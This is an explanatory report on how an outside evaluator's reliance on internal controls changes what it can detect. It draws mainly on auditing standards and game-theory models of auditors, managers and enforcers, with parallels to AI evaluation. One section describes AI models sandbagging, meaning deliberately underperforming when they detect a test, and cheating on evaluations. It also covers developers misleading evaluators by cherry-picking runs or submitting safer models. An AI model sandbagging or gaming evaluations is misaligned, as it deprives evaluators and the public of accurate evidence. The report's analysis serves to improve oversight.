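# How relying on a developer's internal controls changes what outside evaluators can detect

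## What it means for an outside checker to rely on inside checks

An external evaluator is a person or body outside an organisation that checks what the organisation claims about itself. Auditors do this for company accounts. In artificial intelligence, a newer and less organised group of research groups, firms and government institutes examines what developers say about their models' abilities and the strength of their safeguards. Hardly any external evaluators test everything themselves, and they rely on checks the organisation has already run on its own work. How much they rely on those checks affects how hard they look, what an insider could gain from a false report, and how likely an outsider is to notice one.

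Suppose a company pays a supplier's invoice only after a second employee has matched it to an order and a delivery note. If an auditor examining these payments finds that this control works, she inspects fewer invoices herself. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates company auditors in the United States, allows a smaller sample when controls are effective.

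Outside assessors also relied on OpenAI's own experiments before the release of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and alter. A malicious user might retrain the models to give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, so OpenAI did the retraining itself to see how bad the worst case would be. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked the assessors to review its methods and results "rather than repeat similar work" because few groups outside the large laboratories have the equipment and skill for such experiments. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change its procedure, but the assessors had no experimental results of their own to compare with OpenAI's.

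### Controls, tests and false reports

Internal controls are the checks an organisation runs on itself. In a company, they include approvals, reconciliations and the separation of duties between employees. For an AI developer, they are its own evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), monitoring of models in use and incident reporting. An outside evaluator relies on these controls when it does less testing of its own because it judges that they work.

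That judgement needs evidence, and auditors distinguish two kinds of test. A test of controls checks whether an internal control works. For example, the auditor might take 60 payments and see whether the second employee matched each one to an order. A substantive test checks the reported result directly, for instance by asking suppliers what the company paid them. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, an auditor who relies on a control must show that it was well designed and worked throughout the period of reliance. The standard ranks the methods of testing a control from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents and re-performing the control. Asking alone is not enough, so developers' written answers to AI evaluators such as the nonprofit METR would not meet this requirement by themselves.

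Evidence about controls is not evidence about the result. For example, a payment that lacks its approval stamp may still be proper. Cunningham (2025) said in testimony to the US House Committee on Financial Services that a company can have accurate accounts despite weak controls, or misstatements despite strong ones.

AI evaluation has a similar division, though a less clear one. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, separates "confirmatory" assessments, which examine how the developer did its own testing, from "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders apply methods they choose themselves. Confirmatory assessments resemble tests of controls, and robustness assessments resemble substantive tests. Replication, where outsiders re-run the developer's evaluation, has elements of both, because it shows whether the developer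 ran the test competently and also measures the model again. But if the test has a blind spot, the rerun has it too. Reviewing the method on paper might reveal the blind spot, but as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, such a review cannot catch mistakes that appear only when the test runs.

All these checks are used to find incorrect reports, but a report can be incorrect because of an honest mistake, such as a mistyped figure or a faulty scoring script. Misreporting means that the author knows the report is false or misleading. A developer can misreport without stating a false number, for example by running an evaluation ten times and publishing only the most reassuring run. Auditors make the same distinction between error and fraud, which in the PCAOB's *AS 2401* depends on whether the act that caused the misstatement was intentional.

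The distinction between honest error and deliberate misreporting matters because a misreporter can choose a spot that the outsider is unlikely to examine, whereas honest errors occur wherever people happen to make mistakes. Detectability, the probability that a given outside check exposes a misreport or fault that is present, therefore depends on the combination of check and fault. The PCAOB's sampling standard gives the example of an auditor who samples the recorded items in an account. She will never find omitted items this way, however large the sample, and has to start from another record, such as shipping documents. Similarly, an AI evaluator who tests only the models a developer submits won't discover a model the developer never mentioned.

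### The audit risk model

Auditors have a simple formula for how much of their own testing they can give up when controls are good:

AR = IR × CR × DR

Audit risk (AR) is the risk that every check misses a material misstatement and the auditor approves the accounts. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines three related terms. Inherent risk (IR) is how prone an item is to material misstatement before anyone considers the controls. Control risk (CR) is the risk that the company's controls will fail to prevent such a misstatement or catch it in time. Detection risk (DR) is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss a misstatement that exists.

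Detection risk is the only one of these the auditor can choose. She sets a target for audit risk, estimates inherent and control risk, and solves for the highest detection risk she can accept: DR = AR / (IR × CR). Suppose the target is 5% and she puts inherent risk at 100%, the most cautious assumption. The table shows the resulting detection risk at different levels of control risk. The last column gives the sample size she would need if 5% of invoices were false and she recognised every false one she drew. The chance of missing them all in a random sample of n invoices is then about 0.95 to the power n, so she needs n large enough to bring that chance down to the detection risk.

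| Control risk | Allowed detection risk | Chance that the auditor catches a misstatement the controls missed | Invoices to sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 45 |
| 20% | 25% | 75% | 28 |

If controls stop four misstatements in five, the auditor can halve her sample and still meet the 5% target. She is also much less likely to catch the misstatements that the controls let through, but under the formula this is an acceptable tradeoff for the smaller sample.

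Auditors split detection risk further. The PCAOB's version separates the risk that broad comparisons (this year's sales against last year's, say) miss a misstatement from the risk that detailed sampling misses it. If control risk is 10% and the broad comparisons would miss half of all misstatements, the product is already 5%, and the planned detailed sample may be unnecessary. The PCAOB says the model leaves out factors that matter. It also requires some substantive work on every significant account, whatever the auditor thinks of the controls.

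The larger limitation is that this formula represents the client as a fixed hazard. The auditor estimates inherent and control risk much as an engineer estimates the chance of a flood before deciding how high to build a wall. But unlike a river, a manager who is considering a false report can respond to the size of the sample. *Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities* (1990) therefore treats the risk from accidental errors separately from the risk from intentional ones, where auditor and client each act with the other in mind. Game theory is the natural tool for analyzing the second kind.

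### How inside checks change outside detection

Once people can react, better internal checking affects outside detection in three ways. The simplest is that the outsider does less work, which is the only effect the table shows. For honest errors, this does little harm as long as the estimate of control risk is right. But if the auditor believes that control risk is 20% when it is really 50%, checking 28 invoices gives her an audit risk of 12.5% instead of 5%.

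Relying on internal controls can also change an insider's incentive to misreport. A clerk who cannot get round the approval system gains nothing from the auditor's reliance on it. When control risk is 100%, the auditor catches 95% of false invoices. When it falls to 20%, the controls stop 80% and the auditor catches three quarters of the rest, so the clerk's chance of being caught is still 95%. A finance director, however, can order staff to skip the approval. Auditors call it management override when senior people bypass the controls they are responsible for. Only the auditor's check can then catch the director, and the chance of that has dropped from 95% to 75%. Stronger controls have made the director's fraud safer, because the auditor checks less when relying on controls that the director can bypass.

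Where an auditor looks matters as well as how much she looks. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* points out that if auditors concentrate on accounts they consider risky, managers can put the misstatement in an account that looks safe. PCAOB standards provide some defence by telling auditors to vary their procedures unpredictably from year to year, and to look specifically for override in journal entries, accounting estimates and unusual transactions. These measures reduce managers' advantage, but they take effort, which reliance was supposed to save.

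Internal checks can also lower the share of faults an outsider finds when the outsider is just as diligent and the organisation is honest, because the outsider tests only what is left after the organisation has fixed the faults it found. If there are 80 plain faults and 20 subtle ones, an outside check that finds 90% of the plain faults and 20% of the subtle ones exposes 76 of the 100. If the organisation has already removed 70 of the plain faults, the same check exposes 13 of the remaining 30, or 43%. Having far fewer faults is a real gain, but those left are harder to find on average. The definitions in the PCAOB's model allow for this, since they treat the auditor's risk of missing a misstatement as conditional on the controls having already missed it. However, it can be wrong to assume that the auditor is as good at finding these misstatements as at finding misstatements in general.

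How much this matters depends on whether inside and outside checks miss the same faults. An outsider with quite different methods may find the subtle faults easily, but one who uses the developer's own kind of test will not. In AI, a fix may also remove the behaviour that the test detects without removing its cause.

Internal checks also have a large benefit for outsiders, because they leave records that help an outsider decide where to look. An older American standard, the PCAOB's *Consideration of Internal Control in a Financial Statement Audit*, required auditors to use their knowledge of a company's controls to identify what kinds of misstatement could occur and design their substantive tests accordingly. The current rule, the PCAOB's *AS 2110*, likewise includes internal control among the things an auditor studies before designing further tests. A log of rejected invoices that someone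 later resubmitted is a better guide to fraud than a random sample of invoices. Sometimes an auditor has to rely on the inside system. Where a business creates and keeps its records only electronically, direct tests may not provide enough evidence unless the auditor can also establish that the controls over those records work.

Because these effects work in opposite directions, the overall effect of better internal checking on outside detection may be non-monotonic, meaning that it changes direction as the checking improves. For example, suppose a firm has no approval system, and its auditor inspects many invoices and catches most of the false ones. The firm then installs a basic system that keeps no useful record. The auditor trusts it and cuts her sample, so she catches a smaller share of the false invoices that get through. Later the firm adds a log of every approval that a manager overrode.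 She checks those entries first and catches a larger share than she did at the start. Detection fell and then rose, although the controls improved both times. If the log had come first, detection might not have fallen at all.

### Two ways to mislead an AI evaluator

In AI, the developer builds the model and runs the internal controls, while the evaluator checks the model and the developer's claims about it. The public, including the customers and governments that act on the evaluator's report, mostly cannot see the evidence. These roles match those of a company, its auditor and its investors, but unlike an invoice, which stays the same whoever reads it, a model can behave differently when it appears to be in a test.

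A developer can mislead an evaluator by submitting a safer model than the one it sells, leaving out an incident or answering a question narrowly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits of AI developers into four levels, largely by how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At the lowest level, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the peak of practice at the start of 2026, an evaluator has a few weeks with the model and takes the company's statements mostly at face value. At the next level, the evaluator spends months reproducing a sample of the company's internal evaluations, interviewing staff and confirming that the model under test is the one in public use. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not hidden training runs or sophisticated fraud. The two highest levels are meant to detect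 deliberate deception, but they judged that neither was feasible yet.

A model can mislead an evaluator even when the developer is honest. It may sandbag, which OpenAI defines as intentionally underperforming or hiding its abilities when it detects a test. It may also cheat to look more capable than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has caught models cheating in its own evaluations and regards its count as a lower bound, since its monitor may miss some attempts. In its old auditing standard on internal control, the PCAOB cautioned that employees, too, might not apply a control in the same way once the auditor has left the room.

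When a model deceives the developer's own tests, the developer passes on a false result in good faith. Under the definition above, this is an error, not misreporting. Questioning staff or comparing documents will not reveal it, because the staff believe what they wrote. Rerunning the same tests offers little protection, since a model that held back the first time may do so again. The evaluator needs evidence from the model itself, such as its written reasoning, its internal workings, or its behaviour under tests it does not recognise. To detect misreporting by the developer, the evaluator needs different evidence, such as original logs, records of computing use, and accounts from employees who are free to talk.

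## The audit game between a manager who may misreport and an auditor who relies on controls

A manager considering a false report has to guess how hard the auditor will look, while the auditor plans her work around how often she expects managers to lie. The audit risk model leaves out this interaction.

Game theorists study such situations with inspection games. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models an individual who chooses whether to break a rule and an inspector who chooses whether to inspect. An inspection catches a violator only some of the time. The game has a single equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Both players randomise in this equilibrium, so some violations and some inspections always occur.

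Reliance on internal controls adds another layer of checking between the manager and the auditor. The small game below includes that layer. Both the game and its numbers were invented for this report as an illustration.

### A manager, a control and an auditor

A manager files a report, which is false with probability m. He gains B if a false report escapes every check and loses P if any check catches it. He neither gains nor loses from an honest report.

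The company's internal controls catch a false report with probability c and never stop an honest one. The auditor sees only the reports that pass, and she can't tell which are false without testing. She tests a share a of them at a cost of k each. A test exposes a false report with probability d, and each exposure saves her a loss of L, for example the cost of a lawsuit. Both players know all the costs and probabilities, but neither sees the other's choice before making their own.

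Suppose a share q of the reports that reach the auditor is false. A test then saves her q × d × L on average. If that is more than k, she should test everything, and if it is less, she should test nothing. She is content to test some reports and skip others only when the two amounts are equal, which gives

q = k / (dL)

With d = 0.8, k = 8 and L = 100, q is 10%.

Managers must misreport more often than this, because the controls remove some false reports before the auditor sees them. Out of all reports, a share m(1 − c) is false and passes, and a share 1 − m is honest and passes. So q = m(1 − c) / [m(1 − c) + 1 − m], and solving for m gives

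m = q / [1 − c(1 − q)]

The manager compares lying with honesty, which pays him zero. A false report escapes both checks with probability (1 − c)(1 − ad). He breaks even on a lie when this probability equals P / (B + P). If B = P = 1, that is one half, so he will accept an even chance of getting away with it but nothing worse. Solving for the auditor's testing gives

a = [(1 − c)B − cP] / [(1 − c)d(B + P)]

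The auditor's costs determine how often the manager lies, and the manager's payoffs determine how often the auditor tests, because each player's behaviour has to leave the other indifferent between their options. If managers lied less often than the formula for m requires, testing would not be worth its cost and the auditor would stop, which would make lying profitable again. If they lied more often, the auditor would test every report and expose 80% of the false ones, so lying would lose money.

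### Better controls, more escapes

The table follows 1,000 reports through the game as the controls improve.

| Chance that controls catch a false report (c) | False reports filed | Stopped by controls | Share of passed reports the auditor tests (a) | Caught by the auditor | Escaping everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 62.5% | 50 | 50 |
| 25% | 129 | 32 | 41.7% | 32 | 65 |
| 40% | 156 | 62 | 20.8% | 16 | 78 |
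| Just under 50% | 182 | 91 | Almost 0% | Almost 0 | 91 |
| Above 50% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Misreporting rises from 10% of reports to 12.9%, 15.6% and 18.2%, and the share that no one detects rises from 5.0% to 6.5%, 7.8% and 9.1%, before both drop to zero.

To see why, suppose a company with no controls adds a system that catches a quarter of false reports. If managers kept lying at the old rate, fewer than 10% of the reports reaching the auditor would be false, and her tests would no longer be worth their cost. She therefore tests less, which makes lying more attractive, and managers lie more until 10% of the reports that reach her are false again. She now tests 41.7% of them instead of 62.5%.

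The auditor cuts back just enough to cancel the added risk that the controls pose to the manager. His overall chance of escaping detection is one half in each of the first four rows, because he would stop lying if it were lower and always lie if it were higher. Since he lies more often with the same chance of escaping, more lies go undetected.

The auditor's own detection suffers most. Without controls, she has a 50% chance of exposing a false report that reaches her. That chance falls to 33%, then 17%, and nearly to zero as c approaches 50%. Yet she has no reason to object, because she ends up slightly better off overall. Without controls, she spends 5 per report filed on testing and loses another 5 to undetected lies. With c just under 50%, she spends almost nothing on testing and loses about 9.1. If investors bear losses that L does not include, they may be worse off even though the auditor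 is better off.

When c is above B / (B + P), which is 50% here, the controls alone are enough to make the manager expect to lose by misreporting, so misreporting stops even though the auditor has stopped testing. As controls improve, undetected misreporting therefore rises steadily until c reaches this threshold, then drops to zero. A company whose controls improve from 25% to 40% gets closer to the threshold but has more undetected misreporting than before.

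### What the rise depends on

In the game, a manager loses as much when the company's own controls catch him as when the auditor does. This is often unrealistic, because an internal reviewer may return a false figure for correction and tell nobody outside the department.

Suppose the manager faces no penalty when internal controls catch a false report and loses only the chance of a gain. The controls then don't change whether lying is worth the risk in the reports that pass them, so the auditor has to keep testing 62.5% of those reports however good the controls are. Attempts to misreport rise as before, to 18.2% of all reports when the controls catch half of the false ones (c = 50%), because testing is only worthwhile for the auditor if at least 10% of passed reports are false. But the share of all reports that are false and escape both the controls and the auditor falls only from 5.0% to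 4.5%. If the controls caught 90% of false reports, more than half of all reports would be false, since a manager caught by the controls loses nothing by trying, and 2.6% of all reports would be false and escape detection.

For the cases in between, let Pᵢ be the manager's penalty for an internal catch. The share of all reports that are false and escape everyone is then m[(1 − c)P + cPᵢ] / (B + P). This share rises with c whenever Pᵢ is greater than q × P, which with the numbers used here means whenever the internal penalty is more than a tenth of the outside one. With a smaller internal penalty, the share rises more slowly but over a wider range of c. If Pᵢ is 0.5, the share at c = 40% is 6.3% instead of 7.8%, but it keeps rising to 8.3% at c = 67%, after which misreporting stops.

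The illustration also assumes that controls don't change the cost of the auditor's tests, but controls that produce a usable record may lower it. Suppose a log reduces the cost of a test from 8 to 5 when c is 40%. Testing is then worthwhile once 6.25% of passed reports are false. Misreporting is 10% and escapes are 5.0%, the same as without controls. A larger saving would reduce both. Making the test more accurate helps less, because d can't exceed 100%, and even a perfect test at a cost of 8 would leave escapes at 6.3%.

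Stronger controls can also make an auditor's tests more informative. *Signalling Game Models of the Auditing Process* (Cook, 1996) reviews a game by Matsumura and Tucker in which stronger controls reduce clerical errors. Signs of fraud are then easier to see, and the auditor can better judge from a test of transactions whether to look further. When controls are poor, the auditor in this game has to rely on detailed tests with large samples.

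A third assumption is that enough managers would lie if they benefited from it. *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection* (Patterson, Smith and Tiras, 2018) instead gives the manager a fixed probability of being dishonest, and an honest manager never commits fraud. Suppose only 12% of managers in the illustration would ever lie. Little changes until c reaches about 18.5%. Beyond that, fewer than 10% of passed reports would be false even if every dishonest manager lied every time, so the auditor stops testing. Escapes jump from 6% of all reports to almost 10%. They then fall gradually, because the number of liars can't grow, and return to 6% just before c reaches 50%. Detection still gets worse before it gets better, but it does so earlier and more suddenly.

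Harsher penalties have a mixed effect. If P rises from 1 to 3 and there are no controls, managers still lie 10% of the time. The auditor tests half as much because that is now enough to deter them, and the rate of undetected lies rises from 5.0% to 7.5%. But with the higher penalty, controls need to catch only 25% of false reports to stop misreporting. Dassiou and Glycopantis (2019), in *The importance of reputation in the auditing of companies*, study a quite different game, where a client can bribe the auditor. They find that deterring fraud requires penalties, but that their size is not critical. The auditor's rewards for exposing fraud matter more, particularly the higher fees that come with a good reputation. In the illustration, such a reward would be part of L. Doubling L halves q, so managers lie less.

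### The value of a testing minimum

The auditor cannot commit in advance to a level of testing and instead decides each time how much is worthwhile. If she could commit to testing slightly more than the share a in the table, and managers believed her, every lie would cost them money on average and they would stop misreporting.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves this for a general two-player inspection game and credits the idea to a 1966 analysis by Maschler. An inspector who commits to the equilibrium inspection rate leaves the other player indifferent between obeying and violating, and any slightly higher rate makes obedience strictly better. So in the game with commitment the other player obeys. The inspector inspects at essentially the same rate as before, but announcing it and sticking to it prevents the violations that would otherwise occur.

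In the illustration, commitment also removes the rise in escapes. Without controls, committed testing costs the auditor a little over 5 per report, compared with a total of 10 if she doesn't commit. At c = 40%, the figures are about 1.7 with commitment and 9.4 without. With commitment, every improvement in the controls reduces the testing she needs without leading to more fraud.

The promise is hard for the auditor to keep because, if it works, all the reports are honest and her tests find nothing, which tempts her to skip them and save the money. Von Stengel imagines using a roulette wheel to decide whether to inspect, with a probability others can verify. An outside rule that requires a minimum amount of testing can have a similar effect. The PCAOB, for example, requires some substantive work on every significant account, whatever the state of the controls, although it does not specify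 a sampling rate designed to deter fraud.

A minimum testing rate helps only when it is higher than the rate the auditor would have chosen anyway. If a rule required her to test at least 25% of passed reports, nothing would change while c was below 37.5%, because she would already be testing more than 25%. Once c passed 37.5%, the minimum would be enough to stop misreporting. Escapes would peak at about 7.5% of reports instead of 9.1%, and would fall to zero at a lower value of c. The rule matters most when the controls look good enough that testing seems unnecessary.

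Managers have to know the minimum testing rate, but they must not know which reports the auditor will test. Deterrence also depends on having inspections left. In von Stengel's full game, an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover. If the inspector commits to a strategy in advance, the other player obeys until the inspections run out, then violates as often as he can. Similarly, an auditor who promises to sample heavily but uses up her budget by October can't deter misreporting in November.

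### When the manager can override the controls

Management override lowers the effective value of c. The PCAOB makes management responsible for designing and running controls against fraud, so the people best placed to bypass a control may also have designed it. If a control catches 60% of false reports when it operates, but a manager can switch it off half the time, its effective strength is 30%.

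An auditor who knows about the override tests 35.7% of reports. Managers misreport 13.7% of the time, and 6.8% of all reports are false and go undetected. The control as designed was strong enough to end misreporting, but with the override the company has more undetected fraud than it would have with no control.

The result is much worse if the auditor takes the 60% at face value. She expects no misreporting, so she does no testing. A manager now gets away with 70% of his lies, so lying is profitable on average. If every manager is willing to lie, as in this illustration, all of them will, and 70% of reports will be false and undetected. The auditor would probably revise her view once the losses emerged, but many false reports would already be in circulation.

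The 25% minimum is too low to prevent this. With an effective c of 30%, the auditor would need to test more than 35.7% of reports to make lying unprofitable. A rule-maker setting a minimum therefore has to allow for override instead of relying on how well the control performs when people follow it.

### What published models find

The results of published audit games vary with what each player can choose and observe. In *The Theory of Auditing Economics*, Ye (2023) reviews this literature and notes that it lacks a coherent account of how far audit committees, internal auditors and external auditors replace or reinforce one another. The proofs in these papers are easy to check, but Ye cautions that their implications may hold only under each paper's assumptions.

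The early models differed, among other things, on whether a manager can override the controls. According to Cook, Fellingham and Newman developed the first game between an auditor and a manager. The manager decides how much effort to put into the controls, and the auditor decides whether to look at that effort before giving her opinion. Shibano, in *Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities*, then assumed that managers cannot override the controls. Cook objects that any sufficiently large fraud must be able to override them. A later model by Patterson instead set control risk at 100%, so the controls offered no protection against the manager.

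Shibano also assumed that the auditor learns nothing from tests of controls that is useful for her substantive tests. In *The Interaction between Internal Control Assessment and Substantive Testing in Audits*, Smith, Tiras and Vichitlekarn (2000) connect the two stages. Their auditor first assesses how likely fraud is, then carries out substantive tests. The probability of undetected fraud is the same no matter how she divides her resources between the stages, but spending some on assessing controls may save her money.

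Smith and colleagues vary how the auditor splits her work, whereas the table in the illustration varies how strong the controls are. Their result suggests that an auditor who shifts effort from substantive tests to assessing controls does not necessarily let more fraud through. But it gives investors little reason to expect her to catch more, since the benefit in their model is the auditor's cost saving.

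The 2018 model by Patterson, Smith and Tiras helps explain how undetected fraud can stay constant when people's behaviour changes. It has no internal controls, and the manager chooses an amount of fraud instead of simply whether to lie. Let A be the amount a dishonest manager takes, θ the probability that the manager is dishonest, and x the auditor's effort. She misses the fraud with probability e^(−x). Each unit of effort costs her k, and each unit of undetected fraud costs her L. An auditor who will be replaced after the first period increases her effort until one more unit would cost as much as it saves:

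θ × A × L × e^(−x) = k

The expected amount of undetected fraud is θ × A × e^(−x), so it must equal k / L, which doesn't depend on the manager's gains or penalties. For example, if the auditor initially detects two thirds of fraud and the manager's penalty then triples, the model's equations imply that he takes a third less. She responds with less effort and detects only half of what he takes. Undetected fraud is now half of two thirds of the original amount, or one third, the same as before the penalty rose. Smith and colleagues may have reached their result by a different route, but the calculation shows how an auditor's response can cancel the whole benefit of stronger deterrence.

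The calculation above also shows that fraud can fall while audit risk rises. Patterson and colleagues' 2018 paper defines audit risk as the probability that fraud goes undetected. By that definition, audit risk in the calculation rises from one third to one half, while the amount of fraud falls by a third. Patterson and Smith's 2007 paper, *The Effects of Sarbanes-Oxley on Auditing and Internal Control Strength*, models the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which imposed new duties on American public companies and their auditors, including duties over internal controls. In the model, the auditor tests the controls first and uses what she learns to plan her substantive tests. The paper finds that the law leads to stronger controls and less fraud, but also to higher audit risk.

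Fraud falls with stronger controls in Patterson and Smith's model, so their finding does not confirm the illustration, where stronger controls increase misreporting until they stop it. In both, though, fraud can be harder to detect in a company with better controls. A higher chance of missing each fraud is therefore not enough to show that a reform like Sarbanes-Oxley failed, because the amount of fraud also matters.

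Patterson, Smith and Tiras (2024), in *The effects and potential benefits of audit committee oversight*, find that stronger controls may go with either more or less audit effort. Researchers usually presume that they go with less, as they do in the illustration. The relationship depends on how directly the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees financial reporting, supervises the controls, and on how the players' payoffs change. The committee in their model may or may not rely on management to design the controls. An empirical study that finds auditors working harder at companies with strong controls would therefore not refute strategic models as a group.

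Pae and Yoo (2001), in *Strategic interaction in auditing*, let the company's owner choose how much to invest in controls, whose strength is fixed in the illustration. The owner makes this choice knowing that the auditor will respond, and the owner's investment and the auditor's effort together determine how informative the audit report is for outside investors. If the auditor faces a large legal liability to those investors, the owner invests less in controls than would be best for society and the auditor works too hard, while a small liability leads the owner to invest too much and the auditor to work too little. A regulator can reduce the waste by adjusting the liability, but no level of liability brings both the investment and the effort to the social optimum.

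Their result shows a weakness in using auditor liability alone to deter fraud. In the illustration, doubling L from 100 to 200 halves q and reduces misreporting at any given c below 50%. But if the owner expects the auditor to work harder and lets the controls slip from 55% to 45%, misreporting rises from zero to 8.7% of reports, and half of those go undetected. Pae and Yoo's model has no such jump, so this is a possibility suggested by combining their model with the illustration, not one of their results.

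In Cook's own model, the auditor has to look for honest mistakes and fraud at the same time. The manager chooses how much effort to put into the controls and whether to commit fraud, which is easier for some managers than for others. In a numerical example, measures that reduce the risk of missing errors can increase the risk of missing fraud. Making in-depth tests cheaper lowers the rate of fraud, but making ordinary substantive tests cheaper may raise it. The illustration can't show this increase because it has only one test and no honest errors, so making the test cheaper always reduces lying. An auditor with several tests may spend the savings on the easiest one, which may not be the test that worries a dishonest manager.

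## When strengthening one layer of checking weakens another

In many countries, a public enforcement body reviews listed companies' published reports after the auditor has approved them. In the United States, a division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does this. *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2016) presents a model in which stronger enforcement can make accounts less reliable, even though enforcement costs nothing. Policymakers tend to assume that stronger enforcement makes accounts more reliable and that cost is the only reason to limit it. One reason for the model's result is crowding out, where one checker reduces effort because another has become stronger.

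### A manager, an auditor and an enforcer

In the model, a firm has a good or a bad year, and its accounting system produces a high or low signal that is sometimes wrong. The manager sees the signal but not the real outcome. He earns a bonus s if the audited report is high, so he leaves a high signal alone but may try to turn a low one into a high report, which accountants call earnings management. He chooses the probability b that this works, at a personal cost of vb²/2. If the enforcer later exposes the change, he must repay the bonus.

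The auditor receives a fixed fee. She sees the manager's report and chooses her probability g of learning the truth, at a cost of kg²/2. If she succeeds, she learns both the signal and the real outcome and corrects the report to match the outcome. If the enforcer exposes an inflated report that she missed, she loses C in fines and reputation.

The enforcer's fixed budget gives it a chance f of uncovering the signal, but it never learns the real outcome. Ewert and Wagenhofer justify this narrower scope by noting that real enforcers examine only a few items and often announce the topics in advance. If the report differs from the signal, the enforcer alleges an error, but it drops the case if the auditor has evidence that the report matches the outcome. A penalty therefore follows only when the manager inflated a low signal, the auditor learned nothing and the enforcer found the signal.

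The auditor's best choice for a high report is

g = w × f × C / k

where w is the chance that a high report hides a low signal. She doesn't test low reports, because they can never lead to a penalty. The manager's best choice is

b = (s/v) × [(1 − g)(1 − f) + gr]

where r is the chance that a year with a low signal was really good. The square bracket is his chance of keeping the bonus after inflating a report. He keeps it if both checkers learn nothing, or if the auditor discovers that the year was good after all.

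### Why audit effort rises and then falls

The table shows the solutions to these equations for 1,000 firms, using illustrative numbers. The accounts record 210 of 700 good years as low and 60 of 300 bad years as high. The bonus stays fixed, with s/v = 0.4 and C/k = 5.

| Enforcer's chance of finding the signal (f) | Share of low signals the manager inflates (b) | Auditor's chance of learning the truth (g) | Overstated reports after the audit | Understated reports after the audit | All wrong reports |
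|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0% | 156 | 126 | 282 |
| 30% | 26% | 26% | 90 | 156 | 246 |
| 60% | 17% | 37% | 64 | 174 | 238 |
| 90% | 8% | 28% | 57 | 193 | 250 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 60 | 210 | 270 |

Without enforcement, the auditor does nothing, because fear of the enforcer is her only motive in this model. When f rises from 30% to 60%, the enforcer becomes twice as likely to find the signal. Managers inflate fewer reports, but w falls only from 17% to 12%, so the auditor's risk of a penalty grows and she works harder. Auditing and enforcement are complements in this range, meaning more of one leads to more of the other.

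As f rises by half, from 60% to 90%, w falls by half, to 6%. There is now so little inflation left for the enforcer to expose that the auditor can do less, and the two checks have become substitutes. With perfect enforcement, no manager inflates a report and the auditor stops working.

The auditor's withdrawal matters because she was also finding honest errors. The accounts recorded 60 bad years as good, and the enforcer can't detect these errors because each report matches its signal. The auditor corrects 22 of them at f = 60% and none at f = 100%.

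Quality also declines because some earnings management happens to correct accounting errors. Without enforcement, managers inflate 180 reports. In 96 cases they hide a bad year, but in the other 84 the accounts had understated a good year. These corrections are accidental, since the managers only want the bonus. Stronger enforcement removes them along with the harmful changes, so the number of understated reports rises all the way down the table.

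Enforcement actions can also introduce errors. In this example, when the enforcer overturns an inflated report, there is a 47% chance that the year was good and the published report was correct. The table measures quality before enforcement, as Ewert and Wagenhofer do in their main analysis.

More auditing can even encourage a manager to inflate reports. Once f exceeds 53% in the illustration, he is more likely to keep an undeserved bonus if the auditor learns the truth than if she learns nothing. The enforcer will probably take the bonus back if she learns nothing, but if she learns the truth, there is a 47% chance that she finds a good year and her evidence protects his bonus.

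Too much enforcement reduces quality only slightly in one of Ewert and Wagenhofer's own examples, although the illustrative numbers make the effect look large. In this example, the accounts misrecord 20% of good years and 10% of bad ones. Solving their equations with these values gives wrong reports in about 18.1% of cases without enforcement, 17.9% at the best level and 18.0% with perfect enforcement.

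### General results and special cases

For any bonus that gets the manager to work, Ewert and Wagenhofer prove that stronger enforcement always reduces earnings management. They also prove that as enforcement strength f increases, audit effort rises and then falls, peaking at some f between 50% and 100%. Firm value is always higher with perfect enforcement than with none.

In the full model, the owner sets the bonus. As enforcement grows from zero, reports become a better guide to the manager's work, so a smaller bonus is enough to motivate him. But as enforcement approaches perfection, the bonus has to rise again if the accounts sometimes record bad years as good, because the auditor no longer corrects those errors. Between these extremes, firm value can rise or fall, and it need not move in the same direction as reporting quality.

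How stronger enforcement affects reporting quality depends on the accounting system. Perfect enforcement gives better reports than none only if earnings management hides more bad years than it reveals good ones. In Ewert and Wagenhofer's numerical examples, quality often rises and then falls as enforcement strengthens. It rises throughout when the accounts never record a bad year as good, and it falls throughout in an example where 90% of years are good and the accounts misrecord a fifth of all years. Knowing that a country has strengthened enforcement is therefore not enough to predict whether its companies' accounts will improve.

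In the published version, *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Quality*, Ewert and Wagenhofer (2019) state the crowding-out result more cautiously. Auditing and enforcement are still complements when enforcement is weak, but they only "can be" substitutes when it is strong. Ewert and Wagenhofer also consider several ways of strengthening enforcement, each of which may improve or impair reporting and audit quality, depending on the firm's production risk, its accounting system and how the auditor's scope compares with the enforcer's. Stronger enforcement still always reduces earnings management.

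A German reform fits this last result. *Enforcement, Managerial Discretion, and the Informativeness of Accruals* (2021) found that after stricter enforcement began in 2005, managers of listed firms used less discretion in accruals, the accounting entries that record income and costs before or after cash changes hands. But *Deterrence of financial misreporting when public and private enforcement strategically interact* presents a model in which stronger public enforcement can increase misreporting because it crowds out lawsuits by investors, while stronger private enforcement always improves deterrence.

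### When the stronger layer comes before the audit

The enforcer in Ewert and Wagenhofer's model acts after the auditor, whereas internal controls act before her. They note that controls can be seen as an earlier layer of assurance and cite models of it by Smith and colleagues and by Pae and Yoo, but they don't derive the effect of strengthening that layer. They do predict that stronger enforcement is more likely to improve reporting where internal controls are better.

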